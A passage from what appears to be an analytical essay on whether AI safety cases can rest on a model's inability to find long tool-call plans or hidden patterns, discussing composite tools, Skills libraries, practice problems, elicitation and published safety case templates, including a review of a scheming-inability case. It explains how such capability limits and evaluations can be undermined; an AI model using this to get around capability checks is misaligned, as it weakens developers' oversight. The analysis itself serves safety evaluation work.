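possible sequences of two calls. A program that checks a million sequences per second needs about three milliseconds instead of 3,100 years. A model that picks tools at random succeeds once in 2,601 attempts, which is often enough to start learning from rewards. Specifying the original plan takes 56 bits, but the author of the composite tool has already supplied most of them, and the model has to find only 11.

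A composite tool that covers only five of the ten calls still shortens the plan to six calls. That leaves about 1.8 × 10^10 sequences, which the program can check in five hours. A tool that matches no part of the plan enlarges the search by only 22%. Even if the nine-call tool comes with a thousand useless ones, there are only 1.1 million sequences of two calls.

Whoever writes the tool doesn't need to have the behaviour in mind. Software companies routinely bundle steps that their customers often perform together, and a model with a code interpreter can save a successful sequence of steps as a function and later call it in one step. A statement such as "this plan is too long to find" is therefore incomplete without a list of the available tools. In Barzilai and colleagues' definitions, a function is a composition only relative to a given set of operations.

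### Written procedures

Text can also supply a decomposition. Besides published manuals and search engines, agents can now use large collections of "Skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that they can read while working. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million Skills in community collections. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) on 87 professional tasks. Suitable Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

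The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that written procedures add less in fields that pretraining covers better. If so, these models were limited partly by the lack of procedures that someone else already had.

Models did not make up for this by writing the instructions themselves. In the three combinations where an agent wrote its own Skills before using them, its success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no Skills. The agents confidently wrote some incorrect instructions, but they also failed to find some of the files they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. The lower success rate is therefore only limited evidence that models are bad at devising procedures.

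The benefit of Skills may also be overstated. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) notes that in one SkillsBench task, the supplied Skills together almost spelled out the solution. Success rates fell when agents had to find useful Skills in a large collection, so a published procedure helps a model less if the model has to find it alone. But a safety limit also has to hold when a user puts the right procedure directly into the prompt.

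### Practice, partial credit and search

Prakash and Buvanesh raised their model's success rate above zero by changing only the training problems. When half of the problems were a smaller version of the puzzle, with five branches of five points, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually taught the model to solve the original, larger puzzle. A model trained only on the smaller version solved about 65% of the larger puzzles.

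Other easy problems did not help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten branches. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and never learned to backtrack. Practice problems have to be easy enough to earn rewards but still require the method that the hard problems need. Finding such problems may take some trial and error, but that is a much smaller obstacle than an exponential search.

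*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) uses the same idea on simulated robot tasks. The base model succeeded in about 2% of attempts on three sets of tasks, 0.4% on a set of long tasks, and almost never on most tasks in another collection. The training method compares attempts within a group, so it learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 0.4%, for example, only about 6% of groups of 16 would contain a success. The researchers therefore trained first on tasks that already gave a training signal and added others once the model's new skills had transferred to them.

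Developers can also add partial credit to a task that has none. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) describes a system that looks for short quantum circuits by turning a table of zeros and ones into a target table, one operation at a time. An untrained model would never reach the target, so it would learn nothing from a reward for reaching it. The researchers instead reward each step according to how many entries still differ from the target. This can lead the model to choose quick improvements and miss better solutions, so they add a second phase of training that rewards only success.

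This method works only if someone can tell which incomplete solutions are closer to a full one. For the silent lock or a parity with random inputs, nobody can do that without knowing the answer. Useful plans usually give more feedback because they act on files, accounts, machines or people. These tend to return error messages, confirmations and intermediate results, partly because human users need them too. Barzilai and colleagues therefore seem right, for most plans, to expect cases like parity to be rare in practice. But a bad choice can still look harmless for a long time, as with the chess tools.

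Better base models weaken the limit even without partial credit. A proof that one model could not realistically learn a plan from rewards does not cover a model that gets each step right more often.

If each tool call shows whether it was right, a model can find the plan without training by searching at run time, one call at a time. Search is no better than the original guessing when only the complete plan gives a signal, so the limit again holds only for plans like the silent lock.

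### How far away a model is

Measuring a model's distance from a limit is hard. If the model fails 1,000 times in a row, developers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would still give reinforcement learning about three successes per thousand attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million consecutive failures.

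Testing each step separately takes far fewer trials. Someone who knows the ten-call plan can start the model from each correct partial sequence of calls and record how often it chooses the right next call. At 100 trials per step, 1,000 trials give a rough estimate even for a plan that the model would complete once in ten billion attempts. But the estimate leaves out other plans that lead to the same result. The method also can't be used when nobody knows a working plan, which is when a limit would be most valuable.

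Developers could instead measure how success falls as plans get longer, testing plans of two, four and six calls and extrapolating to ten. That gives a safety margin counted in calls, but the composite tool shows that such a margin is unreliable. A model that reliably manages two calls seems to be eight calls short of the behaviour, but one new tool can cut the number of calls required from ten to two.

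### Three behaviours

The conditions give quite different verdicts on different behaviours.

Suppose each of the shop's messages carries a random 100-bit code, and the old replies in its training data are in French whenever a secret set of 50 of those bits contains an odd number of ones. There are about 10^29 such sets. Gradient training on random codes should fail to find the right one. A stronger base model would have no text to recall it from, and wrong guesses don't show whether the model is getting closer. This is a good limit, but it protects only against that exact pattern. If any regular switching between languages counts as the behaviour, the model could choose the language by the last bit.

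The limit also depends on what other information the model can access. If the model can open the archive of old mail with Python and recognises the pattern as a parity, it can recover the set by elimination from about 110 messages. The archive might also include codes with a single 1, which would make the set easy to learn in training. So the limit, like a password, protects only as long as the information is kept from the model.

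Suppose a parcel is stuck in customs, and releasing it takes ten calls, in the right order, to the shop's fifty tools for stock, payments, carriers and official forms. No manual describes the whole procedure. A weak model may well be unable to do this today, but no one should expect that limit to last. The documentation covers each tool, every accepted form returns a confirmation, and simpler parcels need only two or three of the calls. A carrier could also combine most of the steps in one tool next month.

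The third behaviour is the original one, replying in French when the order number has an odd number of prime factors. It requires no hard decomposition, because the rule fits in one sentence, public text contains programs for factoring, and Python can do the computation.

| Condition | French replies keyed to a secret parity | A new ten-call plan | A behaviour described in public text |
|---|---|---|---|
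| Every route needs the hard decomposition | Yes, if only the exact pattern counts | Doubtful, since other plans may work | No |
| Hard in typical cases and in real training | Yes, for random codes and gradient training | Unknown | No |
| Nothing supplies the decomposition | Yes, while the set and readable examples stay out of reach | Not for the single steps, and perhaps not for long for the rest | No |
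| Survives practice, better models and search | Yes, unless easy codes or readable examples are available | Probably not | No |
| Someone can measure the distance | Yes, from the number of secret bits and the available data | Partly, if someone knows a working plan | Yes, and it is close to zero |

Hidden parity therefore comes closest to meeting all five conditions, but few of the behaviours people worry about depend on a secret the model hasn't been given. Long plans are a more common concern, and the argument is much weaker for them.

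### A proof and a failed test

Developers can claim that a model is unable to do something on two very different grounds. One is a proof that no learner of a certain kind can succeed, however much effort anyone puts into prompts or training without changing the kind of learner. Kearns's theorem is an example. From it, developers can also tell exactly what would get around the limit, such as access to individual clean examples. The weakness of such a proof is that the real system may not match the learner it covers.

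A measured inability is evidence about the real system, but only under the conditions tested. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never found the next term of a long circuit when working in text, but it nearly always did with code. A developer who had tested it only in text would have measured a real inability that adding one tool removed. A failed test also doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have lacked the decomposition, the means to execute it, or just a good prompt.

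Test results and theorems can support each other. If a model fails on a hidden parity in tests, and there is a proof that training on random labels could not have taught it, the failure is more likely to persist. No such proof exists for the customs plan, so developers can only claim that the model failed in tests.

### What a safety case has to show about tools

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one for advanced AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that UK AISI researchers have since built on that work with more specific templates. One type of argument is inability, the claim that a system could not cause the harm in question in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.

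In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team lists strategies for causing the harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developers must show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on such tasks), and that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. They must also show that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users would be.

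The fine-tuning requirement is a serious problem for a safety limit based on decomposition. Clymer and colleagues call training on human demonstrations the gold standard. They regard failure under reinforcement learning as weaker evidence because that method only reinforces what the model happens to try. But a demonstration of a plan contains the decomposition, so if the red team can write one, a model that lacked only the decomposition may learn it and complete the task. Otherwise, the developers have only the weaker evidence.

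Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply the inability argument to cyberattacks and say more about elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. For the most demanding cases, they recommend that evaluators give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it, fine-tune it and try many prompts. Evaluators should repeat this over several rounds until further effort brings little improvement, and ideally stop only when no known technique would predictably improve performance by a large amount.

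They also note that this can fail if other groups keep their improvements secret, or if a well-funded group has better training data than the evaluators. They propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still be harmless. This works well if improvements are gradual, but less well for plans with many calls, where one tool can raise the chance of success from almost zero to good.

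SkillsBench suggests how much a model's performance can change without any change to its weights. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 42.1% of the tasks in the OpenHands harness without Skills, and 61.2% in Claude Code with them. A safety case that reports only the first figure understates what people can do with the same model. Safety cases have to specify the harness, tools and written procedures that their claims cover, and explain why nobody will use better ones.

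According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind's safety case left open whether the "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software. The case also gave no period of validity, although it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers were trying to improve.

Often the developer doesn't choose the tools. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use another company's model to write product code. They conclude that such customers would benefit from having a safety case for the model itself to build on, but that developers don't currently provide these. If a safety limit depends on the tool library, the customer would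 have to redo part of the argument for it, because only the customer knows which tools the model will have.

Barrett and colleagues also ask for evidence that a safety case's simplifications are true enough for the decision at hand. This standard is useful for judging the theorems on learning. A proof about exact gradients or random inputs may be true enough to explain why a model has not learned a secret parity from its training labels, but not to rule out a plan when the model has read the manuals and practised on easier versions.

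Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling to more capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on them and that later ones will need other arguments, as models cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the meantime, developers can leave a large safety margin, or watch for better scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) and withdraw the model if scaffolding makes it dangerous. Developers cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download, because they no longer control its weights.

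*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises work on AI safety cases for rarely treating them as something to maintain throughout a system's life. If a safety case relied on the difficulty of decomposition, maintaining it would mean repeating the elicitation tests whenever someone adds a tool, publishes a relevant procedure or replaces the base model.
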